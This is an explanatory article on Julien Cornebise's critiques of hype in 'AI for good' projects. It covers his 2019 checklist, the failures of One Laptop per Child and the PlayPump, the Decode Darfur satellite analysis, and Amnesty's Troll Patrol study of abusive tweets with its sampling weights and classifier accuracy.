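# Julien Cornebise's critiques of AI hype and superficial "AI for good" projects

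## Julien Cornebise and his objections to "AI for good"

Julien Cornebise is a French statistician and machine-learning researcher. He joined the AI company DeepMind early and later led a team that built tools for human-rights and humanitarian organisations. "AI for good" is the United Nations' label for such work, which applies artificial intelligence to humanitarian, human-rights, health or environmental problems. Cornebise has done this work for years and has criticised the way many people do it. In talks and interviews, mostly between 2019 and 2022, he argued that too many well-meaning people choose a technology before looking for a problem, promise more than they can deliver, and produce projects that end after the demonstration. He based some of his warnings on his own projects that fell short.

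### From statistics to Amnesty International

Cornebise trained in computational statistics, which uses computers for probability calculations too hard to do by hand. He worked on Monte Carlo methods, which approximate an answer by running many random simulations. His doctorate, from University Paris VI and Telecom ParisTech, won the 2010 Savage Award of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis, according to useR!'s *Keynote speakers* (2019).

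In 2012 Cornebise joined DeepMind, then a start-up. He told Response-ability.tech, the website of a conference on anthropology and technology, in 2019 that he was the company's sixth researcher. He spent two years on fundamental research and, after Google bought DeepMind, two more creating and leading a health team. The team worked with Moorfields Eye Hospital on eye scans. He left in 2016 and began volunteering for Amnesty International, helping it find destroyed villages in satellite images of Darfur.

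At the UN's AI for Good summit he met two founders of Element AI, a Canadian company that sold AI software to businesses. The Council of Europe's *CORNEBISE Julien* lists him as the company's research director for AI for good and head of its London office. His team had 13 people in a company of about 500. With Amnesty, they measured the abuse women receive on Twitter. The team did not last long, and by May 2020 *AI for social good* (Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues, 2020) referred to Element AI's "former" AI for Good team.

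According to AI Commons' *Julien Cornebise*, he has since worked as an independent consultant to start-ups, charities and public institutions. He also holds an honorary post at University College London. On his home page, Cornebise says he co-founded ShiftLab, a product-development start-up that grew to 31 people, and was its acting chief scientific officer from 2021 to 2023.

### The label and what he dislikes about it

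Cornebise calls AI a goal that keeps moving. A program that could beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov once counted as real intelligence, but people now call it software. The current wave of AI is driven by machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples instead of following step-by-step instructions. To train a program to find burned villages, people sort many images by hand instead of writing rules for what a burned hut looks like from above. The program then adjusts itself until its answers match theirs as closely as possible. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns each item to a category.

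The label "AI for good" dates from June 2017, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. ITU organised the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions, and says over 400 people attended. The practice is older than the label. Tomašev and colleagues trace it to the charity DataKind, established in 2012, and to a University of Chicago programme that began a year later. Google, Microsoft and Mastercard then added their own funding schemes. In 2020, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues still found, in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, only limited understanding of what makes AI socially good or which projects count.

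That has not slowed its spread. ITU's *About us* claims more than 37,000 active contributors and over 50 partner agencies within the UN. Euronews' *Así es la cumbre de IA de la ONU con más visitantes* (2026) reports that the July 2026 summit drew more visitors than any before it. The photographs in Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) show a dancing robot, a robot dog and a robot doing martial arts.

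In a 2022 interview, Cornebise said that he uses the term "AI for good" because the UN does, but that people should use it very carefully. He objected that it invites people to see themselves as saviours bringing a technical answer, and that it implies anyone working on something else is doing "AI for bad". The second objection points to a weakness in the label, which sorts projects by what their makers intend. Tomašev and colleagues note that ordinary commercial products such as search and translation also bring indirect social benefits. A tool made for a good cause can also do harm in other hands, a property that researchers call dual use. Cornebise gave the example of a stick, which can lever a rock off a trapped friend but also has other uses.

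Cornebise thinks engineers should leave it to others to decide what is good. He told Response-ability.tech that ideas of the good differ between cultures and that, as a white man in London, he has a Western bias whose depth he cannot judge. He therefore follows what society and "the people who know best" have defined as good. Deferring to experts does not remove the difficulty, because an engineer still has to choose the experts, and that choice depends on a view of what matters.

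### Technology as a magnifier

Cornebise takes his alternative to the saviour attitude from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft Research India. After a decade of designing technology for education, health and poverty relief, Toyama concluded in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy* that gadgets cannot deliver the human changes on which social progress depends. Cornebise quotes Toyama's amplification thesis, that technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity", in the slides of a 2019 conference talk, *"AI for Good" in R and Python Ecosystems*. Newport's *Technology Alone Won't Make You Better at What You Do* reproduces Toyama's comparison of technology to a lever.

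A lever multiplies the force somebody applies, so it does nothing if nobody pushes. In the same way, better computers will not help if teachers do not know what to do with them. Toyama reports this from Bangalore, where school computers sat locked in dusty cabinets. He adds that phone apps meant to spread hygiene practices in Africa failed to improve health. Technology multiplies bad intentions too, which is how the thesis connects with dual use.

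Toyama also observes, in a talk abstract published by the Dalai Lama Center as *Geek Heresy*, that America's poverty rate held steady through four decades of digital innovation while inequality rose sharply. This is weaker evidence than the cabinets, since nobody knows what the poverty rate would have been without computers.

Awakin, a site that profiles and interviews people, quotes Toyama as saying that technology can work where intent and capacity are already present, or where its backers also invest heavily in people and institutions. The thesis easily fits any outcome after the fact, because success can be attributed to existing capacity and failure to a lack of it. To be useful in practice, it has to prompt project teams to ask at the start what the partner organisation (the charity, hospital or public body with the problem) already does well without the new tool. Amnesty passes that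 test in the Twitter project, since its researchers had interviewed journalists and politicians about the abuse they received before Cornebise's team came to count it.

Cornebise and Toyama both reject technosolutionism, the idea that technology can solve what are mainly social problems. Cornebise told Julia Ziemer, in an interview for a London School of Economics blog, that he was "very much against" it. He said the job is often to find an existing technology and fit it to the need, working closely with charity staff or policymakers who know the problem.

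He applied this to climate change. He thought research on fusion power or controlling the climate should continue, but that it was irresponsible to do damage now in the slim hope of fixing it later. He would rather give tools to activists and regulators. If a government offers tax credits for wind turbines, for instance, AI could help check that the turbines get built.

### The 2019 checklist

Cornebise gave the most compact version of his advice on 12 July 2019 in Toulouse, at useR!, a conference for users of the statistical programming language R. He began with the history of computing projects in poorer countries, a field known as ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development). The field was by then thirty years old and had produced what he called "many fiascos". He named One Laptop Per Child, which aimed to give cheap laptops to schoolchildren; telecentres, which were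 shared public computer rooms; and the PlayPump, a merry-go-round meant to pump water as children played. He presented this history as good news, because newcomers could learn from other people's mistakes. He then showed a slide he had titled "the one slide to remember".

It starts with the path to concrete impact, where he contrasted "batting average" with "measure", putting the second word in inverted commas. He didn't explain "batting average", but in baseball it is roughly the share of attempts that end in a hit, so he probably meant that a team should ask how many of its projects ever help anybody, and should distrust a neat impact score for any single project. Tomašev and colleagues want partners to agree in advance on a metric for the effect they are after and on the minimum performance at which a system adds value.

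Next he told his audience to get rid of hype, which can lead to promises that the data cannot support. The 2020 paper gives an example. Shaqodoon, an organisation that collects spoken feedback from Somali citizens on infrastructure projects, wanted AI to sort the recordings. It first estimated that it had up to 80,000 recordings for the AI to learn from, but only 72 turned out to have high-quality labels in an accessible format. The partners lowered their expectations and went back to collecting better data.

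"No 'Tech Savior', no 'White Savior'" repeats his complaint about the label and adds race. The white saviour is the Westerner who flies in to rescue people without asking what they want. He gave his remedy its own slide: work "hand in hand" with domain experts, who know a problem from working on it, and empower them. He used a comic strip to illustrate what happens otherwise. In it, a newcomer ignores the experts' warning that a problem is hard, tries to solve it, and announces that now everyone knows it is hard.

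He also asked for the right depth of technology and warned against using a complicated model where a simple one would do. Tomašev and colleagues point out that simple methods are quicker to build, easier to maintain and explain, and sometimes perform better, citing a contest to predict the results of restaurant inspections. Data analysis without any machine learning may be enough.

Most bluntly, Cornebise asks researchers whether they are there to solve a problem or "to illustrate your method". Academics can be rewarded for the second, since a new method earns a publication whether or not anyone outside the university uses it. Tomašev and colleagues address the same conflict of incentives more politely, asking universities to give credit for social impact because citations are a poor proxy for it. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI for good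 can cause human rights harms without appropriate safeguards* (2019), another critic also objected to Silicon Valley engineers deploying AI on global problems "they know little about".

Cornebise's remaining items concern what happens after the first results. Projects need a plan for sustainability, by which he meant long-term development and upkeep. He told Ziemer that he wanted to build reusable products instead of one-off projects. He calls the opposite habit "hackathon syndrome": programmers gather briefly, build a prototype and go home, leaving their code abandoned on GitHub, a code-hosting website. Last, he asked where the engineers and designers were. After a research team trains a model, somebody has to build usable software around it and find out how its users spend their day. At Element AI, he worked with a sociologist who interviewed people and observed them at work before anyone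 decided what to build.

The 2020 paper is noticeably more favorable to hackathons than the slide. Its 24 authors credit such events with a "critical role" in gathering momentum and call them a promising way to cut costs, though they too say that lasting impact takes long partnerships. Cornebise's own position has a similar tension. He closed the Toulouse talk by urging the audience to volunteer through DataKind, but volunteers with a few free evenings are the people who leave abandoned code behind. His work for Amnesty also began in his spare time, but it wasn't abandoned because he continued it for years.

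Cornebise is not a sceptic about AI, though his checklist might give that impression. He objects to hyped promises made to hospitals and charities, but he has never denied that the models are getting better. In 2022, days after the release of Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, he said that it had left him speechless for three hours that morning. Two years earlier he would have thought such a thing impossible. He was just as impressed that the developers had released the whole trained model for anyone to download, and that within six days people had built Photoshop plug-ins on it. In the same conversation he worried that nobody could quantify the limits of such models, and said that scientists have a duty to ask what could go wrong with their tools.

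### The public-relations charge

Critics of AI for good often accuse its projects of being technologies in search of a problem, and companies of backing them to improve their image. Cornebise makes the first accusation plainly, but he does not make the second in his 2019 slides or in his interviews with Response-ability.tech and Ziemer. Response-ability.tech lists his keynote at the October 2019 Bristol conference as "AI for Good?", and he said beforehand that the question mark reflected the many open questions about how to do the work. He also worked for a company at the time, and hoped to persuade employers that it was in their interest to let scarce AI specialists work on problems the specialists cared about.

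The charge about motive comes from others, above all Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that companies use AI for social good "as a shield" while selling technology that fuels war. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, counted the speakers on the main stage of that year's AI for Good summit. Of the 82 speakers, 37 (45.1%) came from industry, five (6.1%) from universities and three (3.7%) from civil society organisations.

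The count shows only who spoke. Industry speakers were well short of a majority, and a speaker's employer is not evidence of whether a given project in Kampala or London works. Birhane's account of her keynote at the same summit is stronger evidence, at least about the organisers. She says they told her two hours before the talk to alter her slides or withdraw. They objected to mentions of Gaza, to a slide about Meta's data practices, and to one that showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and other companies under a call for no AI in war crimes. She cut a good deal, kept the last slide and gave the talk.

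Birhane and Cornebise agree about technosolutionism, and the amplification thesis lends her some support, since it holds that a technology's effects depend on whose intent it magnifies. They disagree about the label "AI for good", which Cornebise kept using, with warnings. In AI Now Institute's *AI for Good*, an interview from February 2026, Birhane calls it "a way to paint a positive image of AI technologies" and says she would abandon it. She would redirect support to small, community-run projects that don't claim to be doing good, and have governments demand empirical evidence from anyone who makes that claim.

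## Choosing a problem with the people who have it

Cornebise asks researchers whether they have come to solve a problem or to illustrate a method. The answer affects a project from its first week. A researcher who wants to publish a new way of recognising objects in images needs a task on which it beats rival methods, and a public dataset that others have already used, so that the scores are comparable. If the researcher wants to help a human-rights group document burned villages, they have to find out what the group would do with a list of villages. The labelled pictures probably don't exist, so somebody has to make them. The project succeeds when the investigation goes faster or further than before, and if an old method achieves that, the researcher may have little to publish.

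A project can serve both research and practical use. Cornebise told Response-ability.tech that the real excitement was in combining the two, and his own work on burned villages produced a conference paper. He asks which aim gives way when they conflict. Two of the failures he listed in Toulouse, One Laptop per Child and the PlayPump, show what can happen when a project starts with the device.

### One Laptop per Child

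In 2005 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a sturdy "$100 laptop" for children in poor countries. Governments ended up paying about $200 each. By comparison, low-income countries spent about $48 a year on each primary pupil, according to *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012). Peru bought the most laptops, 902,000.

Cristia and colleagues ran the first large randomised trial of the programme, in 319 rural Peruvian primary schools. Laptops went to 209 schools chosen at random and not to the other 110, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the laptops. After about 15 months the treated schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the others, and the children used them. But the average effect on maths and language scores was practically zero, at 0.003 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures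 how widely pupils' scores spread around the average). The margin of error allowed for a gain or loss of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers also saw some improvement in general reasoning and verbal fluency, which Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues describe as inconclusive in the published version (2017).

Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn how to teach with laptops. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten years of records from 531 rural schools that were not in the first trial. Of these, 296 were randomly assigned to the programme and 235 to the comparison group (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024 draft). The researchers found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or entering university.

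*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a research brief by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), rules out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations on the second-grade national exams. The share of pupils moving up a grade each year fell by one percentage point. Some comparison schools received laptops from 2011 onwards, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in access was wider. The children got better at using the programme's own laptop, but not at using the internet.

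The laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 books, but no software tied directly to maths or language lessons and no clear guidance for teachers on which activities matched which parts of the curriculum. Teachers in treated schools were supposed to get 40 hours of training. They were more likely than teachers in untreated schools to get some, but their digital skills did not improve, and classroom use of computers rose only a little. The designers had assumed that lacking a computer held children back. In other developing countries, programmes that combined technology with extra, guided lessons have raised scores, so computers can help when someone has worked out what to teach with them. This is largely what Toyama's amplification thesis would predict.

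The programme also had a willing partner in Peru's government, which chose it and paid for it. But the ministry's enthusiasm did not show what a teacher in a rural school with several grades in one room needed.

### The PlayPump

The PlayPump's merry-go-round was supposed to lift water from a borehole into a 2,500-litre tank. Its backers wanted to install 4,000 pumps by 2010 and bring clean water to up to 10 million people in ten African countries. In 2006 Laura Bush, then US First Lady, announced $16.4 million for the project.

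UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System* (2007) reproduces the promoters' figure of up to 1,400 litres an hour. But people involved with the pumps in Mozambique told the evaluators that filling the tank took about four hours of continuous pumping, which works out at 625 litres an hour. PlayPumps' own website gives a maximum of around 1,000.

Simple arithmetic before the first pump was built could have shown that even the highest of these figures was far too low for the plan. The 4,000 pumps were meant to serve ten million people, or 2,500 people per pump. Ten hours of unbroken play at 1,400 litres an hour would have given each person 5.6 litres. At the rate reported from Mozambique, each would have got 2.5 litres.

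Children also don't play for ten hours without a break. Stanford Biodesign's *PlayPumps International* (2012), a teaching case, cites evaluators in Mozambique who often found children sitting on the wheel and chatting, then saw them rush to spin it when the visitors walked over. An aid worker in Malawi saw children do the same whenever a foreigner arrived with a camera, which may explain why donors thought the pump was popular. At other times he found women struggling to turn the wheel by hand. He filmed a man filling a 20-litre bucket, which took 3 minutes 27 seconds with the PlayPump and 28 seconds with an ordinary handpump. That is a single demonstration, but users in Mozambique also complained that collecting water now took 114 minutes instead of 47.

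Many of these places already had a handpump, which the installers took away. At 63% of the Zambian sites that UNICEF visited, users said that nobody had consulted them adequately and that they preferred the old pump. The sample may have been only eight sites, since the evaluation's percentages for Zambia all fit that total. Each PlayPump cost about $14,000, enough for several wells with handpumps.

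Stanford Biodesign concludes that the project "never targeted the right need". The effort of working a pump handle had rarely kept people in Africa from clean water. Money, upkeep, water quality and scarcity were bigger obstacles. By 2010 dozens of PlayPumps stood idle in Mozambique and many villages had their handpumps back, according to *The PlayPump What Went Wrong* (2010), from Columbia University's Earth Institute. That year the organisation behind the PlayPump gave its assets to another charity, Water for People, which planned to offer the pump as one choice among several. The Case Foundation, one of the project's main funders, decided that the pump worked best at places such as large primary schools.

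One Laptop per Child supplied a tool without working out how it would lead to learning. The PlayPump's backers replaced equipment that people were content with, and the replacement took more labour. In both cases, the people who used the equipment every day could have pointed out the problem early.

### Interviews first, technology second

Cornebise's remedy is mostly to involve people in the right order. Domain experts first define the need and what would count as a good result. Field researchers then talk to the people who would use the system. He told Response-ability.tech that they ask what people are trying to achieve, how they do it now, where they get stuck and what makes the work meaningful to them. Engineers then help judge what is feasible. The resulting plan covers where technology would help and where it would not.

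At Element AI, a design research team did this job. Cornebise worked with a sociologist who was also a data scientist, and his colleagues included an anthropologist and people trained in psychology, information science and design. Interviews of this kind turn up facts that engineers wouldn't think to look for. In Mozambique, for example, women told UNICEF's evaluators that they were embarrassed to turn a merry-go-round in front of strangers who didn't know it pumped water, for instance beside a public road.

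The team decides how advanced the technology needs to be only after this, and a tool that already exists is often enough. The project that took Cornebise to Amnesty shows how much such a tool can achieve.

### Decode Darfur

War broke out in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003. Amnesty had gathered evidence of burned villages there for more than a decade, but its few trained analysts could examine only small areas, and most Darfur villages were not on any map. In late 2016 Amnesty asked the public for help through a website, Decode Darfur. Volunteers would first search satellite images for villages in the East Jebel Marra area, then compare earlier and later images to find the ones that had been destroyed. Amnesty International UK said that several people would see each image and that their answers would count as verified when they agreed.

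*Witnessing atrocities* (Cornebise, Worrall and colleagues, 2018) reports that 28,600 volunteers from 147 countries gave 13 million answers about 2.6 million image tiles, each about 100 by 100 metres, in a little over three weeks. (Amnesty later put the area mapped at over 300,000 square kilometres, but 2.6 million tiles of this size would cover only about 26,000.) Volunteers could ask about a puzzling image on a forum with one click. An Amnesty expert answered at first, and experienced volunteers gradually took over. Cornebise and colleagues credit this feedback for the quality of the answers, and mention a leading British charity that had no such system and had to close its volunteer unit because the data were poor.

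None of this involved machine learning. Cornebise learned of the project by chance, when he heard someone from Amnesty give a talk about it. On the podcast Learning Bayesian Statistics in 2022, he recalled seeing an expert who had trained a crowd, and thinking that the crowd might be able to train a neural network, a type of machine-learning program. He had time and the right skills, so he offered them after the talk.

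Cornebise and Daniel Worrall, then a doctoral student at University College London, first checked the volunteers' work against an expert's labels for 4,187 tiles. The crowd's majority vote matched the expert's judgement remarkably well. Adding more volunteers per tile reduced false sightings, up to a point, but did not help the crowd find more of the villages. That suggests volunteers tended to miss the same ones, and the researchers thought a fuller tutorial might help.

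For the classifier, the researchers used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that others had already trained on a large collection of unrelated pictures. They adjusted it with 132,000 of the volunteers' labels, half of them showing signs of human presence and half not. They found that they didn't need a deeper network and that 25,000 labels would have been enough. They also rotated the training images to add variety, and one simple improvement was to make sure that the rotation didn't push small huts out of the frame. This helped cut the error rate from about 6% to about 4%.

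The model's labels matched the volunteers' on about 96% of tiles in a test set split equally between inhabited and empty tiles. Real desert is almost all empty, which makes the task harder than the test. Cornebise and Worrall also looked at tiles where the model and the volunteers disagreed, and highlighted the parts of each image that had influenced the model's output. In two examples, the model had detected signs of habitation that the volunteers had missed, though the researchers say they hand-picked these examples. They then ran the model over half a million square kilometres and put the results on a web map, where Amnesty's researchers could browse them and correct the labels. Using the map, they noticed that villages in the middle of the desert had an empty ring around them, with isolated huts further out.

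The team next tried the model about 1,600 kilometres to the south, where Uganda, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. It marked dwellings almost everywhere on the Ugandan side, which looked like a failure until the researchers examined the images and saw small clusters of huts all along the roads, a pattern quite unlike Darfur's. They judged this by eye and said a proper measurement would need more expert labels. The result is encouraging, but nobody knows how many huts the model missed there.

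Amnesty also needed to detect destruction, not just find villages. Three experts labelled about 11,000 further tiles for this, and the adapted model classified between 90% and about 95% of its test tiles correctly. Element AI's engineers later rebuilt it with sharper commercial images and compared 40 variants of the same standard network. They worried that a model trained only to detect destruction would learn to spot buildings, since an empty desert has nothing to destroy, so they had it estimate separately whether a tile contained nothing, intact buildings or destroyed ones. Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020) reports that, in the final test, experts had marked as destroyed 85% of the tiles the model flagged, and the model found 81% of all the destroyed tiles.

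The biggest obstacle was the price of the images. A single high-resolution set covering all of Darfur would have cost several million dollars. Free images from the European Space Agency show ten metres of ground per pixel, which is too coarse to make out a hut. The team tried something new, a program that combines several blurry images of one place into a sharper one. The program had tripled the resolution of another satellite's images, but Darfur needed about a fivefold increase, and images from different satellites didn't line up. The team ran out of time and staff before it could adapt the program. Although this research addressed a real need, the off-the-shelf network did more for Amnesty.

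### What a good partner cannot settle

Partner organisations often don't know what is feasible, so strictly requiring them to state a need before the technologist responds would work badly. Cornebise told Response-ability.tech that domain experts may have no idea how AI could help them, and that the two sides work this out together. Amnesty hadn't asked for a neural network in Decode Darfur, but sometimes the expert makes the first move, as when a clinician at Moorfields approached DeepMind.

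Whether the work already exists seems to matter more than who makes the first approach. Amnesty already had a question, an expert and millions of labels, and would have carried on without Cornebise, whereas the PlayPump's backers started with a merry-go-round and then looked for boreholes. Even so, chance meetings favour some people over others. Cornebise said in 2022 that his advice to trust in serendipity might not suit everyone, since he was a white man in his thirties, living in a big city, with time on his hands. Charities outside the cities where AI researchers go to talks are also less likely to get an offer of help.

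Whom the partner speaks for is less clear. Cornebise said on the podcast that the people who know the real problems are in hospitals, at Amnesty and in other charities. But Amnesty's staff don't live in the villages, and the 2018 paper describes no consultation with the villagers. War and closed borders may have made consultation impossible. The villagers still had a stake in the project, because a map of surviving villages could guide the next attack. Amnesty assesses such risks before it shares data, and says organisations should be ready to drop a project if they can't reduce them. This protects the villagers but leaves the decision with Amnesty.

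Cornebise responds by admitting his Western bias and surrounding himself with people from as many backgrounds as possible, while accepting that some bias will remain. This may make teams better informed, but it gives people in Darfur no say. Hernández Jurado and Maitra (2025) go further in *The 'AI for Good' Agenda*, an article for Tech Policy Press. They want affected communities to lead projects, starting with defining the problem, and to consider every low-tech option before AI.

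Hernández Jurado and Maitra also make a political objection that better consultation would not fully meet. In Argentina, Microsoft was a partner in a system that supposedly predicted with 86% accuracy which girls were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. They argue that the system turned a question about sex education, contraception and poverty into one about individual girls, and put those girls under more surveillance. The system was announced in 2018, during the country's debate on decriminalising abortion, and its supporters included politicians who openly opposed abortion. Hernández Jurado and Maitra criticise Colombia's welfare-scoring system on similar grounds. When officials added predictions of people's capacity to earn, the rules for getting help became harder to see, and people who lost out found it harder to object.

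In her interview for the AI Now Institute, Birhane says that ending hunger or violence against women takes political will, negotiation and the restructuring of existing systems, none of which AI supplies. She adds that current AI systems carry the inequalities in the data they learn from, so using them on such problems is "naive at best", whatever the intentions.

Cornebise would accept much of this. The Darfur paper cites an earlier satellite project in the region to illustrate why technology alone can't solve geopolitical problems. When the podcast's host asked what he would work on with unlimited time and money, he chose empathy, because he thought people needed more of it before technology would help them. His better reply is that he prefers activists and regulators as partners. Decode Darfur was meant to produce evidence that survivors and campaigners could use to demand justice. Hernández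 Jurado and Maitra approve of similar projects, such as a map of murdered women that activists in Mexico made to challenge their government's lack of openness.

But this reply is itself political. Someone who helps Amnesty document attacks by the Sudanese government has taken a side. Taking that side was defensible, but it fits poorly with his policy of letting others define the good. Engineers working on the pregnancy system in Argentina could have said that they were also leaving that decision to others.

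Cornebise would probably still disagree with Hernández Jurado and Maitra about when to give up on a system. He told Response-ability.tech that predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast crime, was completely biased because its data were. He was proud of the data scientists who admitted the mistake and wanted to fix it, and he spoke of stopping such a tool "until we get it right", which assumes that a right version is possible. Hernández Jurado and Maitra's objection to the Argentine system would hold even if all its predictions came true.

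## Measuring what a model can do and reporting its limits

Cornebise proposed stopping predictive policing tools until they work, which requires someone to know whether they work. Charities and governments often can't judge this themselves. In October 2019, he told e-Estonia, which promotes Estonia's digital government, that his team at Element AI explained what was hype to everyone who came asking, and said so when something wasn't feasible yet.

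Such advice depends on good measurements. The team measured most carefully in Troll Patrol, the 2018 project that counted abusive tweets for Amnesty. Cornebise said on the Learning Bayesian Statistics podcast that it was probably the proudest project of his career.

### What Troll Patrol counted

Amnesty International's *Troll Patrol* (2018) covered 778 women in Britain and the United States, of whom 324 were politicians and 454 were journalists. The politicians included nearly every woman in the House of Commons and the US Congress. The journalists worked for outlets ranging from Breitbart and the Daily Mail to the Guardian and the New York Times. During 2017, 14.5 million tweets mentioned at least one of these women.

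Volunteers read a sample of the tweets, with names hidden, and marked each one as abusive, problematic or neither. "Abusive" meant that a tweet broke Twitter's own rules, for example by threatening people or attacking them for their race, gender or religion. "Problematic" meant hurtful or hostile, especially if repeated, but less intense than abuse. According to Amnesty's press release, *Crowdsourced Twitter study reveals shocking scale of online abuse against women*, Twitter responded to the results by asking Amnesty to clarify "problematic", citing the need to protect free expression.

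Twitter had a point, because most of the headline figure comes from the problematic category. Amnesty reported that 7.1% of mentions were abusive or problematic, which came to 1.1 million in the year, or one every 30 seconds. Only about 1.2% to 1.3% were abusive, which is roughly 190,000, or one about every three minutes. Amnesty acknowledges that problematic tweets may be legitimate speech, and says it counted them because hostility has a cumulative effect. Cornebise recalled that a prominent journalist wrote to thank the organisers because the results explained an unease about Twitter that direct threats alone did not.

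The true total was probably higher, because the team collected the tweets in March 2018 and missed any that had already disappeared, including those from suspended accounts. The study also can't show that women receive more abuse than men in the same jobs, because it included no men. An interviewer asked Amnesty about men in a broadcast transcribed by WOSU (2019).

### From 14.5 million tweets to one percentage

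In his 2019 slides, Cornebise summed up the method as "ML to humans to ML to humans", where ML is machine learning. *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues, 2019) gives the details.

The team started with a random selection of up to 10,000 tweets a day, 2.2 million in all. From these it drew 215,000 at random, taking more from busy days so that the sample matched the year's traffic. More than nine in ten tweets were harmless, so with this sample alone, volunteers would have spent most of their time on harmless tweets and the researchers would have collected few examples of abuse. The team added 60,000 tweets that a prefilter, a simple classifier reused from Amnesty's 2017 study of women MPs, had flagged as likely abuse.

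The extra tweets made abuse look more common than it was. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each tweet a weight:

weight = share of such tweets on Twitter ÷ share of such tweets in the sample

Here "such tweets" means tweets from the same day with the same prefilter result, flagged or not flagged. If the sample has too many tweets of one kind, each of them counts for less.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the prefilter flags 1,000 of 10,000 tweets. Of the flagged tweets, 400 are abusive, as are 360 of the other 9,000, so the true rate, which nobody knows yet, is 7.6%. Volunteers label 500 flagged tweets and 500 unflagged ones, and on average they find 200 abusive tweets in the first group and 20 in the second. The raw rate is therefore 22%, almost three times the true rate.

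Flagged tweets make up 10% of the total but 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.2. Unflagged tweets make up 90% of the total and 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 1.8. The 200 abusive tweets that were flagged now count as 40, and the 20 that were not flagged count as 36. The total is 76 out of 1,000, or 7.6%, which is the correct rate.

In this example, the estimate of the overall rate is hardly more precise than one from 1,000 random tweets. But volunteers find about 220 abusive tweets instead of 76, which gives the researchers far more material for comparing kinds of abuse and training a model.

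The correction works even with a bad prefilter, as long as the tweets it doesn't flag can also be selected. This mattered for Troll Patrol because, when three experts on online abuse labelled several hundred tweets as a check, the prefilter had flagged only 27% of the ones they considered abusive or problematic.

By August 2018, 4,537 volunteers had given 337,000 labels to 157,000 tweets, and more than 6,500 people had taken part by the time Amnesty published. The volunteers could consult a video tutorial, definitions and examples. A warning appeared after they marked a tweet as abusive, to limit the effect on their mental health.

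Volunteers and experts often disagreed among themselves about whether a tweet was abusive, problematic or neither. Delisle and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Raw agreement would have been misleading, because two people who each marked 7% of tweets as bad at random would still agree about 87% of the time. The volunteers' kappa was 0.26. The experts, who study abuse for a living, had a kappa of 0.54, which is only moderate agreement.

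The team used a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much its results depended on which tweets happened to be sampled. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled tweets, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the percentage and repeats the process, usually thousands of times. The spread of these percentages gives a margin of error.

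Amnesty put its margins of error in a separate methodology note rather than beside its percentages. The margin for the overall rate was probably tiny, since a simple random sample of 200,000 tweets would estimate a rate of 7.1% to within about 0.1 percentage points. Estimates for smaller groups, such as Latina politicians and journalists, are less certain.

The bootstrap can't reveal a mistake that runs through all the labels, because every new sample repeats it. Such mistakes are the larger source of uncertainty in Troll Patrol. In the technical paper's comparison, the experts agreed with only 41% of the volunteers' flags, and the volunteers caught 53% of the tweets the experts flagged. The volunteers therefore flagged nearly 30% more tweets than the experts did. An error of that size would move the headline rate by one or two percentage points. Amnesty says its final estimate drew on both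 sets of labels, which may have removed part of the error.

### The classifier

The team also trained a model to detect abuse. The model combined BERT, then a new language model from Google, with a list of words common in abusive tweets. Delisle and colleagues measured its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are abusive or problematic, and its recall, the share of all abusive or problematic tweets that it flags. They treated the experts' majority vote as the correct label.

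| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilter from 2017 | 40% | 27% |
| Perspective API, Google's public tool | 29% | 52% |
| Element AI's model | 50% | 44% |
| Volunteers | 41% | 53% |

The model did about as well as the volunteers, which was impressive for 2018 but far from good enough to run by itself. Out of 1,000 typical tweets, the experts would object to about 71. The model would flag about 62, half of them wrongly, and miss 40 of the 71.

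Ordinary accuracy, the share of all tweets classified correctly, would not show this. The model would be right about 93% of the time, but so would a program that never flagged anything. A charity that hears only "93% accurate" from a supplier can't tell whether the model is any better than that program.

Amnesty disclosed the weakness but described it confusingly. It said the model had "about a 50% accuracy level" and explained that, in every 14 tweets, the model flagged two and the experts flagged one. This doesn't match the technical paper, in which the model flags slightly fewer tweets than the experts. Two in 14 would be right only if the model also caught every abusive tweet, or if Amnesty was describing a later version set to flag more.

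Amnesty was still right to conclude that such a model should at best help trained moderators, not replace them. Element AI put the model online for three weeks so that people could see its limits for themselves.

### When one error can discredit a campaign

Cornebise gave a practical reason for being so careful on the podcast Learning Bayesian Statistics. A flaw in an academic paper may embarrass its author when a reviewer attacks it, but if a campaign's figures are flawed, Twitter or the New York Police Department can accuse Amnesty of inflating the problem, and the whole campaign may fail.

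By that standard, Amnesty's publications contained some avoidable risks. The most serious was in the finding that newspapers and broadcasters picked up most readily. Amnesty announced that black women were 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in "abusive or problematic" tweets, but in its own breakdown the 84% applies to abusive tweets alone. For both categories together, the rates were 11.1% for black women and just under 7% for white women, so the rate for black women was about 65% higher. The press release also printed the 84% next to rates of one in ten and one in fifteen, the first of which is only 50% higher than the second.

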